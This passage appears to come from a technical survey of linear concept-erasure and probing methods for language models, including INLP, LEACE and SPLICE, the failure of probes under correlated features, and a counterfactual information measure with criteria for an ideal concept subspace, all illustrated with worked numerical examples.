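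If that holds, the points within a correctly chosen subspace lie along a few lines, and each has a close neighbour. A subspace that cuts across two groups contains all their combinations, so its points are spread out. The method, neighbor distance minimization, rotates the space, divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, and adjusts the rotation to minimize the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbour within each block. It starts with many small blocks and merges two of them whenever their mutual information stays above a threshold. Huang and Hahn argue that, loosely, this makes the subspaces as independent of one another as possible.

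In a toy network that represented 40 features, in two exclusive groups, in 12 dimensions, the method recovered the two subspaces almost perfectly. For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used five tests based on parts of the model that earlier research had explained. Each test replaces the content of one subspace at a time and measures how concentrated the effect is, from 0 for an even spread to nearly 1 when a single subspace accounts for the whole effect. The method averaged 0.71, against 0.56 for the best of five alternatives and 0.21 for a random rotation, though the best alternative did better on some measures in two of the five tests. The method also doesn't label the subspaces it finds, so a researcher looking for grammatical number has to work out which one contains it, if any does. For a given concept, the method is for now more useful for checking a candidate computed from labelled examples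 than for replacing it.

### Choosing among the methods

For a concept with two values, the difference of class means is the natural first candidate. It takes little compute, works with few labels, and spans the line that R-LACE and LEACE would find. For more values, the differences between the class means span a subspace whose dimension is at most one less than the number of values. R-LACE is worth the extra compute mainly when a researcher wants to remove fewer dimensions than that and needs to know which removals would most reduce a probe's performance. INLP is hard to recommend now, except for reproducing older results, because the number of directions it removes depends as much on the procedure as on the model.

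The choice between mean projection and LEACE depends on how the rest of the representation will be used. LEACE does less damage when the aim is to erase a concept and keep the vectors useful. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant, SPLINCE, that also preserves the covariance with a second label, such as profession. Testing the linear subspace hypothesis, as set out in the previous section, requires the remaining part to lie in the orthogonal complement of the removed subspace. An orthogonal projection that removes the same subspace as LEACE meets this requirement, but LEACE's own non-orthogonal projection does not.

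A fair report on any of these methods gives the score on held-out texts, names the probe family, includes results from a non-linear probe, and compares the result with that of removing a random subspace of the same size. These checks do not protect against a flaw in the labelled sample. If plural subjects in the sample tend to occur in longer sentences, the class means differ in sentence length as well as grammatical number, and all four methods remove some information about both.

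## How correlated features mislead probes and erasure

If plural subjects tend to appear in longer sentences in the labelled sample, a probe for plural subjects may also use sentence length. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a common kind of probe uses such correlated features even when the representation encodes the concept perfectly and the probe doesn't need them. They also proved that two families of erasure methods fail as a result.

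### Why a probe uses a feature it does not need

When a concept is only weakly encoded, a probe can gain accuracy from anything that correlates with it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that predict the concept but are not causally necessary for it. Kumar and colleagues consider a case where the probe has no accuracy to gain. They distinguish the features that change when one changes the concept in the text from all other features, which they call main-task features because a second classifier needs them. Their result rests on four assumptions:

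- The representation is fixed and centred on zero, and the concept and the main task occupy separate coordinates.
- The concept's coordinates alone let a linear probe classify every training text correctly.
- Among the texts closest to the decision boundary of the best such probe, the main-task coordinates alone also separate the concept values.
- Training maximizes the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest text.

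Under these assumptions, the trained probe always gives the main-task features some weight. When the concept occupies a single coordinate, the third assumption is also necessary, because without it the probe gives those features no weight. The fourth assumption is less restrictive than it looks, since under mild conditions a probe trained with the usual logistic loss on perfectly separable data approaches the maximum-margin solution.

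In a small example with invented numbers, the first coordinate encodes profession (positive for surgeons, negative for nurses) and the second encodes gender (positive for men, negative for women). The four combinations of profession and gender are equally common. The clean probe uses only the second coordinate.

| Group | Representation | Distance from clean probe's boundary | Distance from tilted probe's boundary | After one round of INLP |
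|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1.12 | (0, 0) |
| Female nurses | (−0.5, −1) | 1 | 1.12 | (0, 0) |
| Male nurses | (−0.5, 2) | 2 | 1.57 | (−1.2, 0.6) |
| Female surgeons | (0.5, −2) | 2 | 1.57 | (1.2, −0.6) |

Both probes classify every text correctly, but the tilted one, with weights proportional to (1, 2), has the larger margin. The proof by Kumar and colleagues works the same way. Tilting the boundary by a small angle t reduces the nearest texts' distance from it by a fraction of about t²/2, but adds about t times their profession coordinate. For small t, the increase is larger than the reduction. The other texts end up closer to the boundary, but they started far enough away that they don't limit the margin when t is small.

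Profession and gender are uncorrelated across the whole sample. They correlate only among the texts nearest the boundary, but that correlation tilts the probe by 27 degrees.

### How the error spreads to erasure

INLP, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its direction, removes the line through (1, 2) in this example. Before the projection, a profession classifier that reads only the first coordinate classified everyone correctly, and its scores didn't depend on gender. Afterward, as the last column of the table shows, it gives male surgeons and female nurses the same score of 0, while female surgeons score 1.2. The projection has made the classifier less accurate and its scores dependent on gender. Removing the second coordinate instead would have erased gender without affecting profession.

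Kumar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, features mix this way whenever the probe gives the concept some weight, and that further projections can't undo the mixing. They also prove that removing each new direction shortens the representations, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in them. In the example, this takes two rounds. After the first, only one line remains, with male nurses and female surgeons at opposite ends. A new probe can still partly predict gender from that line, so INLP removes it too.

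This theorem does not apply to the difference of class means, which does not maximize a margin. The difference points exactly along the gender coordinate when the four groups are equally common, but an overall correlation between gender and profession tilts it. If 90% of the men are surgeons and 90% of the women are nurses, it tilts by 20 degrees towards profession. Mean projection and LEACE both remove that tilted line.

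Adversarial removal fails for another reason. This method trains the representation jointly with a main-task classifier and a probe for the concept, so that the classifier does well and the probe does badly. Kumar and colleagues analyse a version that adds a trainable linear layer on top of a fixed representation. Suppose this layer outputs one number, from which a classifier predicts profession and a probe predicts gender. A layer that passes on only profession may hold the probe to 50% accuracy. A layer that mixes in a little gender may do the same while giving the profession classifier a larger margin, so training for the main task favours the mixture. To show that the combined objective also favours it, Kumar and colleagues further assume that the two labels agree on the texts nearest the clean main-task boundary, and that the concept features there help the main classifier more than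 they help the probe.

### Experiments with classifiers that ignore the concept

The theorems assume separate coordinates and a maximum-margin probe, conditions that real networks may not satisfy. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested the methods on four datasets without assuming these conditions. They used RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, for the three real datasets and sums of GloVe word vectors for the synthetic one.

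| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence contradict the first? | Negation words such as *no* or *never* |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the sentiment positive or negative? | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

They varied how often the two labels agree, from 50% of texts (no correlation) upwards. They trained a classifier only on texts that share the same concept value, so that it would not use the concept. A sound removal method should not reduce this classifier's performance.

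With INLP, the clean classifier's main-task accuracy on the synthetic data eventually fell to 50%, which is chance, and it fell faster the more the labels agreed. At every level of agreement except 50%, accuracy also fell to chance on MultiNLI and ended below 60% on the two Twitter datasets. Some of the damage may occur because INLP removes more directions than it needs to, but the exception at 50% agreement indicates that correlation plays a large part.

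Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic data, the researchers changed a sentence's length and measured how far the classifier's predicted probability moved. The classifier ignored length before INLP, but with 80% agreement, INLP had made it depend on length by the point where main-task accuracy began to drop. Changing the length then moved the prediction by about 25 percentage points.

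A drop in performance after INLP therefore doesn't show that a model was using the concept, which is another reason to be cautious about Lasri and colleagues' results on BERT.

For real data, where one can't simply edit the concept, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score. It uses the minority texts, those that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without negation words:

ψ = | 1 − (accuracy on minority texts) / (a clean classifier's accuracy on minority texts) |

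If a classifier gets 60% of these texts right and a clean one gets 80%, the first has a score of 0.25. On the synthetic data, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of editing sentence length, so it is a reasonable stand-in for that effect.

By this score, adversarial removal reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI but left it well above zero. On the other datasets, it did not significantly reduce reliance compared with ordinary training. On the synthetic data, the score was zero after ordinary training but nonzero after adversarial training. Adversarial training also made an initially clean MultiNLI classifier rely on negation. The concept probe's accuracy stopped falling at roughly the share of texts where the concept and main-task labels agree. This is expected even after perfect removal, because the main-task features still predict the concept that well. But a representation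 that retains the concept could give the same accuracy, so the probe can't confirm that removal worked.

These experiments used small models from 2019 or earlier, and the theorems cover a fixed representation. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on a probe will fail in similar ways. The geometric argument does not depend on model size, but finding out how much damage correlation does in a large language model would require experiments on one.

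### The verb example

The difficulty remains even if we replace the probe with an exact measure of information. Guerner and colleagues show this with a counterexample inspired by Kumar and colleagues. As in the picture from the first section, the horizontal axis represents the verb (*go* or *walk*) and the vertical axis represents its number. The correct erasure sets the vertical coordinate to zero.

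Now suppose the model writes only *goes*, 70% of the time, and *walk*, 30%. The entropy of grammatical number is 0.88 bits. After the correct erasure, the horizontal coordinate still determines which verb comes next. In this case *go* is always singular and *walk* always plural, so the remaining part contains all 0.88 bits about number, as if the erasure had done nothing.

The correlation need not be perfect. Suppose the model uses all four forms:

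| | Singular | Plural | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *go* | *goes* 0.60 | *go* 0.05 | 0.65 |
| *walk* | *walks* 0.10 | *walk* 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

The entropy of number is again 0.88 bits. Given the verb *go*, 92% of forms are singular, which leaves 0.39 bits of uncertainty. Given *walk*, 29% are singular, which leaves 0.86 bits. The average is 0.65 × 0.39 + 0.35 × 0.86 = 0.56 bits, so knowing the verb provides 0.88 − 0.56 = 0.32 bits about number. A correlational measure taken on representations as they occur gives this 0.32 bits after the correct erasure.

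A researcher who chooses the projection that leaves the least information would therefore choose the wrong one. For example, suppose each context determines the next word, and the context's representation lies at that word's corner of a square: *walk* at (1, 1), *walks* at (1, −1), *go* at (−1, 1) and *goes* at (−1, −1).

| Line that the projection keeps | Bits about number | Bits about the verb |
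|---|---|---|
| The whole plane (no erasure) | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Horizontal axis (correct erasure) | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Diagonal through (1, −1) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Nothing (P = 0) | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the diagonal gives a lower remainder than the correct erasure because it moves the two most common words, *goes* and *walk*, to the same point, but this destroys most of the information about the verb. Keeping any single line here leaves a remainder above zero bits, so only the projection that deletes everything reaches zero.

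Guerner and colleagues say that P = 0 is also necessary when the model writes only *goes* and *walk*. This is slightly too strong if each word corresponds to a single point, since projecting out the line through the two points also leaves zero bits. But that projection still hides the verb, because with only these two words, verb and number determine each other, and any projection that hides one also hides the other.

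The conflict arises for any layout of the points. If the verb can be read exactly from the remaining part Ph, then Ph contains at least as much information about number as the verb does, because no computation on Ph can add information. In the milder case, that is at least 0.32 bits. No choice of P can therefore remove all information about number and keep the verb intact.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to stop others from inferring an applicant's gender has reason to worry about every clue, including profession, so the 0.32 bits are a real leak. But finding where a model encodes grammatical number requires a measure that does not count the verb as part of number. Guerner and colleagues trace the problem to a common cause, the preceding text, which determines both parts of the representation and so makes them vary together. The next section covers their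 solution, a counterfactual distribution that pairs the parts independently.

### Control tasks and balanced samples

A probe's accuracy can mislead because, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a probe can score well just by memorizing which words have which label. Hewitt and Liang introduced an early safeguard, the control task, in 2019. It gives each word type a random label and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe does almost as well on random labels as on real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents the concept. Hernandez and Andreas's arbitrary part-of-speech tags, described in the first section, served a similar purpose.

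Control tasks detect when a probe has too much capacity to memorize, but not when it uses a correlated feature, because random labels have no systematic relation to profession or to anything else the probe might confuse with the concept. The tilted gender probe above has only two weights, so it could not memorize random labels for a large vocabulary and would pass the check while pointing 27 degrees away from the gender coordinate. Kumar and colleagues question whether such refinements can make probing robust, since their probe goes wrong even under the most favourable conditions.

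Balancing the sample addresses the correlation more directly. In the example of surgeons and nurses, making the four groups equally common corrects the difference of class means, but not the maximum-margin probe, which failed on that same balanced sample. Balancing also requires the researcher to know which feature correlates with the concept and to have labels for it. Kumar and colleagues suggest using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as *The kid* and *The kids* for number. People or handcrafted rules can produce these pairs. With good pairs, other features cancel out even if nobody has identified them. The result depends on how varied the pairs are and whether they cover every aspect of the concept. For many concepts, it is hard to say what the matching text would be.

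### Protecting a known feature

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, accept the correlation and try to limit the damage. Their method, SPLICE, is the one that appeared in the previous section under the name SPLINCE. It takes labels z for the concept and labels y for a feature to protect, and looks for the map P that changes the representations least on average, subject to two conditions:

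P · Cov(h, z) = 0 and P · Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y)

The first condition is the one LEACE meets, and it guarantees that no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess. The second keeps the covariance with the protected label unchanged. A solution exists as long as the two sets of covariance directions share no direction after whitening.

The milder verb distribution shows that SPLICE protects a correlated feature but is no better than LEACE at finding the concept subspace. We measure both coordinates from their means and label the words ±1 for number and for verb. The covariance with number is then (0.58, 0.84), and the covariance with the verb is (0.91, 0.58). Let q = x₁ − 0.69x₂. LEACE maps each representation to (q, 0), and SPLICE maps it to (1.79q, 1.14q). LEACE reduces the covariance with the verb to (0.51, 0), while SPLICE leaves it at (0.91, 0.58). Both keep only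 q, which still mixes verb and number, since *go* and *goes* differ in q by 1.38 even though they are the same verb. Both also delete the line through (0.58, 0.84), which is 35 degrees away from the true number axis.

Since only q remains in either case, a new classifier can learn the same things from both. More generally, Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that delete the same subspace lead to identical predictions if a linear classifier is retrained without regularization (a penalty on large weights) and the loss has a unique minimum. The choice of projection matters when training includes such a penalty or when the rest of the model stays fixed, as it usually does in a language model. With regularized classifiers for profession and for toxic language, SPLICE's advantage over LEACE grew as the correlation between the two labels increased.

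Holstege and colleagues gave language models prompts about people in various professions and measured the odds that the next word is *he* rather than *she*. They separated stereotypical cues (*plumber*) from factual ones (*waiter* versus *waitress*), then erased the stereotype score from the last layer while protecting the factual score. The table shows the factor by which the odds change when a score rises by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

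| Model | Cue | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotypical | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotypical | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | Factual | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotypical | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models. However, it made the effect much stronger than it had originally been in the two Llama 2 models and lost almost a third of it in Llama 3 8B, so preserving a covariance evidently does not guarantee that the model's behaviour is preserved. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when SPLICE should outperform LEACE. They also report that SPLICE can distort the representations and sometimes fails in middle layers.

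### The price of separating two directions

Some distortion is unavoidable when two directions are close together. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, give a lower bound. Let u be the direction to keep and v the direction to delete, both of length 1, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. If a linear map P satisfies Pu = u and Pv = 0, then it must lengthen some vector by a factor of at least

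1 / √(1 − ρ²)

To prove this, we write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s, where s has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. Applying P to both sides gives u = √(1 − ρ²) Ps, so P stretches s to length 1/√(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 1/√0.19 ≈ 2.29, so any noise along s comes out more than twice as large. The factor is only 1.15 at ρ = 0.5, and it rises to 7.1 at ρ = 0.99. When the two directions are the same or opposite, no linear map can keep one and delete the other. The bound is exact, because the map P = u(u − ρv)ᵀ/(1 − ρ²) attains it.

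An orthogonal projection avoids the amplification but damages the direction we want to keep. At ρ = 0.9, projecting out v shrinks u to 0.44 of its length. A more general version of the bound shows that, at the same ρ, any map that deletes v completely and lengthens no vector must move u by at least 0.56 of its length.

In the verb example, the covariances with number and with the verb have a cosine of 0.92, so SPLICE has to amplify some direction by a factor of 2.57. The true axes for verb and number are perpendicular, so a map that deleted one and kept the other would amplify nothing. The amplification is due entirely to correlation in the text, which makes two perpendicular encodings appear almost parallel in any method that works from covariances.

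Samanta and colleagues tested the extreme case in a toy network that compresses 16 features into 4 dimensions, with features A and B pointing in opposite directions. Across 30 trained networks, removing B's direction raised the average squared error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.046, and LEACE raised it to 0.044. They stress that this does not contradict LEACE's guarantee, which covers only linear prediction of the erased concept. The bound concerns directions rather than information, so when A and B are statistically dependent, as verb and number are above, keeping all of A can preserve information about B even if their directions are perpendicular.

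## Measuring concept information with the model's own probabilities

Probe scores, including V-information, depend on the chosen family of probes as well as on the language model. Guerner and colleagues call such measures extrinsic and propose an intrinsic one based on the language model's own probabilities. The model already turns representations into predictions with a fixed softmax over word scores, so no separate predictor has to be trained. But the softmax gives probabilities for words, not for grammatical number, so the measure also needs a rule that maps words to concept values.

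### Labelling words with concept values

A concept set is a finite, non-empty set of values. For verbal number it is {singular, plural, n/a}. The labelling rule, ι(c | context, word), equals 1 if the word has the value c in that context and 0 otherwise. After *The kids*, *walk* is plural and *consternation* is n/a.

The rule gives every occurrence exactly one value, an oversimplification that Guerner and colleagues acknowledge. In *You walked to the store*, the subject could be one person or several, and the French adjective *marron* (brown) can be masculine or feminine. The rule may use context to decide such cases, but a simple word list labels *walks* singular wherever it occurs. The calculations below assume a word list.

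Including the value n/a greatly changes what the measure covers. Suppose one word in ten is a verb with a number, and 70% of those verbs are singular. The three-valued concept then has an entropy of 0.56 bits, but 0.47 of those bits concern only whether the next word is such a verb. A subspace with all the information about this concept would mostly contain information about parts of speech. Guerner and colleagues dropped n/a in their experiments, which leaves two values and a one-dimensional concept subspace. The verb example also drops n/a.

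### One distribution for words, values and representations

To calculate mutual information, one needs to know how often each concept value occurs together with each representation. The model itself can supply these frequencies. As it writes a text, every position has a representation h of the words so far, a next word x, and the value c that the rule gives to x. The joint distribution is

p(x, c, h) = Σ p(text) · (share of positions in the text with this x, c and h)

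where the sum runs over all texts the model could write and p(text) is the probability that it writes that one. Each text counts according to its probability, regardless of its length. For example, suppose the model writes either *The kids walk* or *The dog walks to the park*, each half of the time. *Walk* takes up a third of the positions in its text and *walks* a sixth of the positions in the other. Their probabilities are therefore 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17 and 0.5 × 1/6 = 0.08, although each word occurs once.

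Summing this distribution over the words gives p(c, h), the joint distribution of concept value and representation. We can use a sum instead of an integral because each text has one representation and there are only countably many finite texts.

### Concept information and the rest of the word

Guerner and colleagues define the concept information in the representations, I(C; H), as the mutual information from the first section, calculated with this distribution. H alone is the representation at a randomly drawn position, and H(C) is still the entropy of C.

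Since the model draws the next word from the softmax, I(C; H) depends on how strongly each representation favors singular or plural forms. If every representation allows only one of the two, I(C; H) equals the entropy of grammatical number, which is 0.88 bits in the verb example. If the model is less certain, I(C; H) is lower. With the output vectors from the first section, the representation (1, 1) gives plural forms a probability of 88%, and (−1, −1) gives singular forms the same. If 30% of contexts are at the first point and 70% at the second, I(C; H) is only 0.40 bits, while the entropy is 0.93 bits.

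I(C; H) doesn't measure whether the model's grammar is right. A model that consistently wrote *walks* after plural subjects and *walk* after singular ones could have as much information about number as a model that never made a mistake. Guerner and colleagues accept this, since they want to measure the model's own notion of the concept. A probe trained on the correct labels instead measures whether one can recover the right answer from h.

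Their second quantity is what the representation reveals about the next word beyond its concept value:

I(X; H | C) = Σ p(x, c, h) log₂ [ p(x, h | c) / (p(x | c) p(h | c)) ]

This is the additional information in h about whether the next word is *walks* or *goes*, once we know that it is a singular verb. With a word list, the word determines its own label, so the two quantities add up to I(X; H), all the information in h about the next word.

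In the milder version of the verb example, the model uses all four forms and each context determines the next word. *Goes* makes up 86% of the singular forms, which leaves 0.59 bits of uncertainty about the word, and *walk* makes up 83% of the plural forms, which leaves 0.65 bits. The weighted average is I(X; H | C) = 0.61 bits. Adding the 0.88 bits about grammatical number gives the full 1.49 bits that h contains about the next word. In the stricter version, with only *goes* and *walk*, the number already determines the word, so I(X; H | C) is zero.

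### Pairing parts from different texts

The obvious test of a candidate subspace, replacing h with the remaining part Ph and calculating I(C; Ph), gives a nonzero result even after the correct erasure. In the previous section, it gave 0.88 bits in the stricter version and 0.32 in the milder one. This happens because both coordinates depend on the same text. If texts that lead up to *walk* are mostly about groups, the verb coordinate predicts the number coordinate, although neither influences the other.

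The problem is worse in a real model, where representations have hundreds of dimensions. Two texts will rarely have exactly the same remaining part, so each remaining part occurs with only one concept part. Ph then identifies the text it came from. I(C; Ph) therefore equals I(C; H), as Guerner and colleagues note, and the erasure appears to have removed no information about the concept. The same would be true of almost any other small subspace, so an exact correlational measure couldn't distinguish a good candidate from a bad one.

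Their solution is to combine parts from different texts:

1. Draw a text, compute its representation h, and keep the concept part a = (I − P)h.
2. Independently draw another text, compute its representation h′, and keep the remaining part b = Ph′.
3. Add the two parts to get a new representation, a + b.
4. Apply the model's softmax to a + b, and label the possible next words with the rule.

The result is the counterfactual distribution, written q:

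q(x, c, a, b) = p(a) p(b) p(x | a + b) ι(c | x)

Each part keeps the frequency it has in the model's texts, and only the pairing changes. To see what a remaining part b contributes on its own, one averages the model's predictions over concept parts from all texts:

q(x | b) = Σₐ p(a) p(x | a + b)

In the original distribution, the weight in this sum is p(a | b), which is 1 for the concept part from the same text and 0 for every other. Replacing p(a | b) with p(a) makes the two parts independent, just as assigning a drug at random makes treatment independent of patients' earlier health. In a randomized trial, a systematic difference between the groups must therefore come from the drug. Here, if the grammatical number of the predicted verb still varies with b, the variation must come from b's effect on the softmax, because b no longer carries information about a.

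Counterfactual information therefore depends on what the softmax uses, unlike a probe score. If a model encodes the plural along a line perpendicular to every output vector, as in the first section's example, exchanging the part of h along that line doesn't change any word's score. The line has zero counterfactual information about number, even though a probe can predict number from it.

### The verb example recomputed

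In the stricter version, 70% of contexts lie at (−1, −1), where the model writes *goes*, and 30% at (1, 1), where it writes *walk*. If we draw the two coordinates separately, each is −1 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3. Multiplying these probabilities gives the counterfactual distribution, provided the model writes the corresponding form at each of the four corners.

| | Singular | Plural | Total |
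|---|---|---|---|
| *go* | *goes* 0.49 | *go* 0.21 | 0.70 |
| *walk* | *walks* 0.21 | *walk* 0.09 | 0.30 |

Both verbs are now singular 70% of the time, so knowing the verb no longer helps to predict the number. The vertical coordinate still determines the number completely. In the milder version, the verb is *go* 65% of the time and each verb is again singular 70% of the time, so the four probabilities become 0.455 for *goes*, 0.195 for *go*, 0.245 for *walks* and 0.105 for *walk*. The table compares the results in bits.

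| Information | Stricter, as it occurs | Stricter, recombined | Milder, as it occurs | Milder, recombined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About number, in the number axis | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| About number, in the verb axis | 0.88 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| About the word beyond number, in both axes | 0 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 |

Recombining the parts also increases the information about the word that isn't about its number. Once verb and number are independent, knowing the number no longer helps predict the verb, so all the information about the verb counts as separate from the concept.

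The verb axis has zero bits even when the model is uncertain. With the softmax from the first section, the odds of *walk* against *walks* and of *go* against *goes* depend only on the vertical coordinate. The number axis has 0.40 bits in this case, instead of 0.88.

The counterfactual measure also corrects the wrong choice from the previous section. In the milder version, keeping the diagonal through (1, −1) left 0.14 bits about number, which seemed better than the 0.32 bits left by the correct erasure. Some recombined representations now fall at new points such as (2, 0), where the scores for *walk* and *walks* are equal and each number gets a probability of one half. When these cases are included, the diagonal leaves 0.04 bits, while the correct erasure leaves none. The difference is small because the remaining part on that diagonal is the same for 85% of texts and so carries little information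 of any kind.

Deleting the whole representation (P = 0) also leaves zero bits about number, so this quantity alone can't identify the right subspace. The second quantity distinguishes the two deletions because, under the counterfactual distribution, deleting only the verb axis keeps all 0.93 bits about the word beyond its number, while P = 0 keeps none.

### What still comes from outside the model

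Guerner and colleagues write that the labelling rule is the only thing they add to the language model, and that it is "rather uncontroversial". This is mostly fair for grammar. Their lists pair singular verb forms such as *absorbs* and *accepts* with *absorb* and *accept*, and masculine French adjectives such as *actif* with feminine ones such as *active*. But the singular list includes *accounts*, *addresses* and *aims*, which can also be plural nouns, and a list can't separate the two uses the way a rule that uses the context can.

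The description fits less well for the other concepts they tested. These come from CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, and concern whether an opinion is positive or negative. Their list labels *sweet* positive and *salty* negative for food, and *quiet* positive and *silent* negative for noise. Someone else could reasonably sort these words differently and would then be measuring a slightly different concept, so the number of bits is intrinsic only relative to a list that people wrote.

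Because the model's unrestricted samples were often too poor to have a clear concept value, Guerner and colleagues also allow text from other sources, such as human writing. The model still computes the representations, but their frequencies then reflect that source rather than the text the model generates.

The measure's largest outside input is the candidate subspace, because it scores a projection P but does not produce one. Searching for the P with the best score is possible in principle, but Guerner and colleagues found it computationally intractable because of the nested sums over representations. Even with a sample of 1,000 texts, each P in the search requires a softmax over the whole vocabulary for each of a million pairs of parts. They therefore took their candidates from existing methods such as LEACE, which they fitted to labelled natural text. If correlations in that text skew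 the candidate, the counterfactual measure can reveal the error but not correct it.

How well a subspace isolates a concept can depend on the method used to find it. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) trained linear probes inside and outside several candidate subspaces. On the BERT biographies that Belrose and colleagues had used, they compared a LEACE subspace for gender with one spanned by the weights of a logistic regression. Inside either one, a probe predicted gender as well as it did from the full representation. Almost no information about gender remained outside the LEACE subspace, but a probe could still predict gender outside the regression subspace. A researcher who probed only inside either subspace could therefore conclude that it was where BERT encodes gender.

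Naowarat and colleagues also used separate data for estimating the subspace, training the probes and testing them. Earlier work often used the same data for the first two steps, and on that data LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can detect the concept outside the subspace. The guarantee did not carry over to new data. In HuBERT, a speech model from 2021, they estimated a subspace for speaker identity from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others, and much of the information about who was speaking lay outside the subspace. This leakage disappeared when they estimated the subspace from the data that also trained the probes. Estimating it from 1,172 speakers, while keeping it at 40 dimensions, reduced the leakage only slightly.

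Speaker identity is an especially hard case because new speakers add new values to the concept, whereas grammatical number keeps the same values, singular and plural. Even when the values are fixed, a subspace that fits one labelled sample may fit another less well, whether it is evaluated with an intrinsic measure or a probe. The intrinsic measure removes the need to choose a probe family and the data to train the probe. A poor score can still mean either that the model has no suitable subspace or that the method failed to find it.

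### Representations that no text produces

In the stricter verb example, the model never writes *go* or *walks*, yet the counterfactual distribution gives them a combined probability of 42%. This probability comes from the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which no text produces. One can object that a model's behaviour at these points reveals little about how it works on real text. The milder version avoids this objection because all four corners occur in real text, and recombining only changes their frequencies.

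In real models, swapping coordinates between representations will probably produce some points outside the natural distribution. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of natural representations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost one gives a point r√2 from the centre, which is outside the disc. The paper proves that enough swaps will leave the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. In its experiments, three common intervention methods produced measurable departures from the natural distribution.

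Grant and colleagues argue that the harm from such a departure depends on the claim it is meant to support. It is harmless to many claims if the later computation ignores it, but it can mislead if it activates parts of the network that are inactive on real inputs. In one of their constructed examples, adding the difference between two class means to a representation of class B changes the network's answer to A. But in one of the two cases, the answer changes only because of a hidden unit that is never active for real inputs of either class. When they move the altered representation back into the range of real class A representations, the unit turns off and the answer is no longer A. The experiment would seem to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use on real inputs.

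This danger is smaller for the counterfactual distribution, at least when h is the last layer's representation. Only the output step follows, and a word's score is simply the sum of what the two parts contribute:

e(w) · (a + b) = e(w) · a + e(w) · b

No hidden units lie between the last layer and the output probabilities, so an unusual combination of parts at that layer cannot switch any on. Recombining parts at an earlier layer could. Even at the last layer, two parts that never occur together could give a high probability to a word that the model would never write in either original context, because training does not directly optimize predictions for such combinations.

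Guerner and colleagues acknowledge that the two parts are probably never independent for a real concept. They argue that this doesn't matter because they want a measure on which the correct subspace scores best, not a description of representations that occur. If the probabilities of the concept values depend only on the concept part, the remaining part has zero counterfactual information about the concept, however strongly the two parts are correlated in real text. The verb example illustrates this, and the reasoning holds for any P with that property.

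The answer is convincing for a perfect subspace but weaker for the imperfect candidates that researchers actually have. If a candidate leaves 0.2 bits in the remaining part, some of that may come from combinations far from anything the model encounters, and the score alone doesn't show how much. In tests on synthetic data, Grant and colleagues found that the further the interventions departed from the natural distribution during training, the worse the resulting subspace worked on classes left out of training. They recommend that researchers report such departures, which would also make a counterfactual score easier to interpret.

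## The four criteria for an ideal concept subspace

Deleting a whole representation removes all information about grammatical number, so finding little of that information in what remains can't by itself show that a candidate subspace is right. Guerner and colleagues therefore define four criteria, all calculated with the counterfactual distribution q, which combines concept parts and remaining parts of representations from independently drawn texts. Erasure and encapsulation concern information about the concept, while containment and stability concern the representation's other information about the next word.

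### Definitions

As before, a is the concept part, b the remaining part, C the concept value and X the next word. I_q(C; b) is the information b carries about C under q. I_q(C; a, b) is the information a and b carry about C together, which equals the information in the whole recombined representation. Each criterion has a tolerance ε, a small positive number of bits.

Erasure requires that the remaining part carry almost no information about the concept:

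I_q(C; b) < ε

This excludes a subspace that misses a second copy of the concept. Suppose singular and plural are equally common, two perpendicular coordinates are both +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and both affect the word scores equally. A candidate containing only one coordinate leaves the other in the complement. Recombination makes the two coordinates disagree half the time, and the singular and plural forms then get equal scores. The model still writes the form that matches the leftover coordinate 75% of the time, so 0.19 bits about number remain outside the candidate. The diagonal line between the two coordinates leaves no information about number outside it, because both copies vary together along that line.

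Encapsulation requires the concept part to carry almost all of the information about the concept:

I_q(C; a, b) − I_q(C; a) < ε

This criterion is the linear subspace hypothesis from the first section, with a tolerance added and q in place of the original distribution. It excludes subspaces that are too small. In the two-copy example, the recombined representation has 0.50 bits of information about number and the single coordinate has 0.19, so the candidate is missing 0.31 bits.

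Containment requires that the concept part reveal almost nothing about the next word beyond its concept value:

I_q(X; a | C) < ε

It excludes subspaces that are too large, such as one that covers the verb as well as its number. Stability requires the remaining part to keep almost all of that other information:

I_q(X; a, b | C) − I_q(X; b | C) < ε

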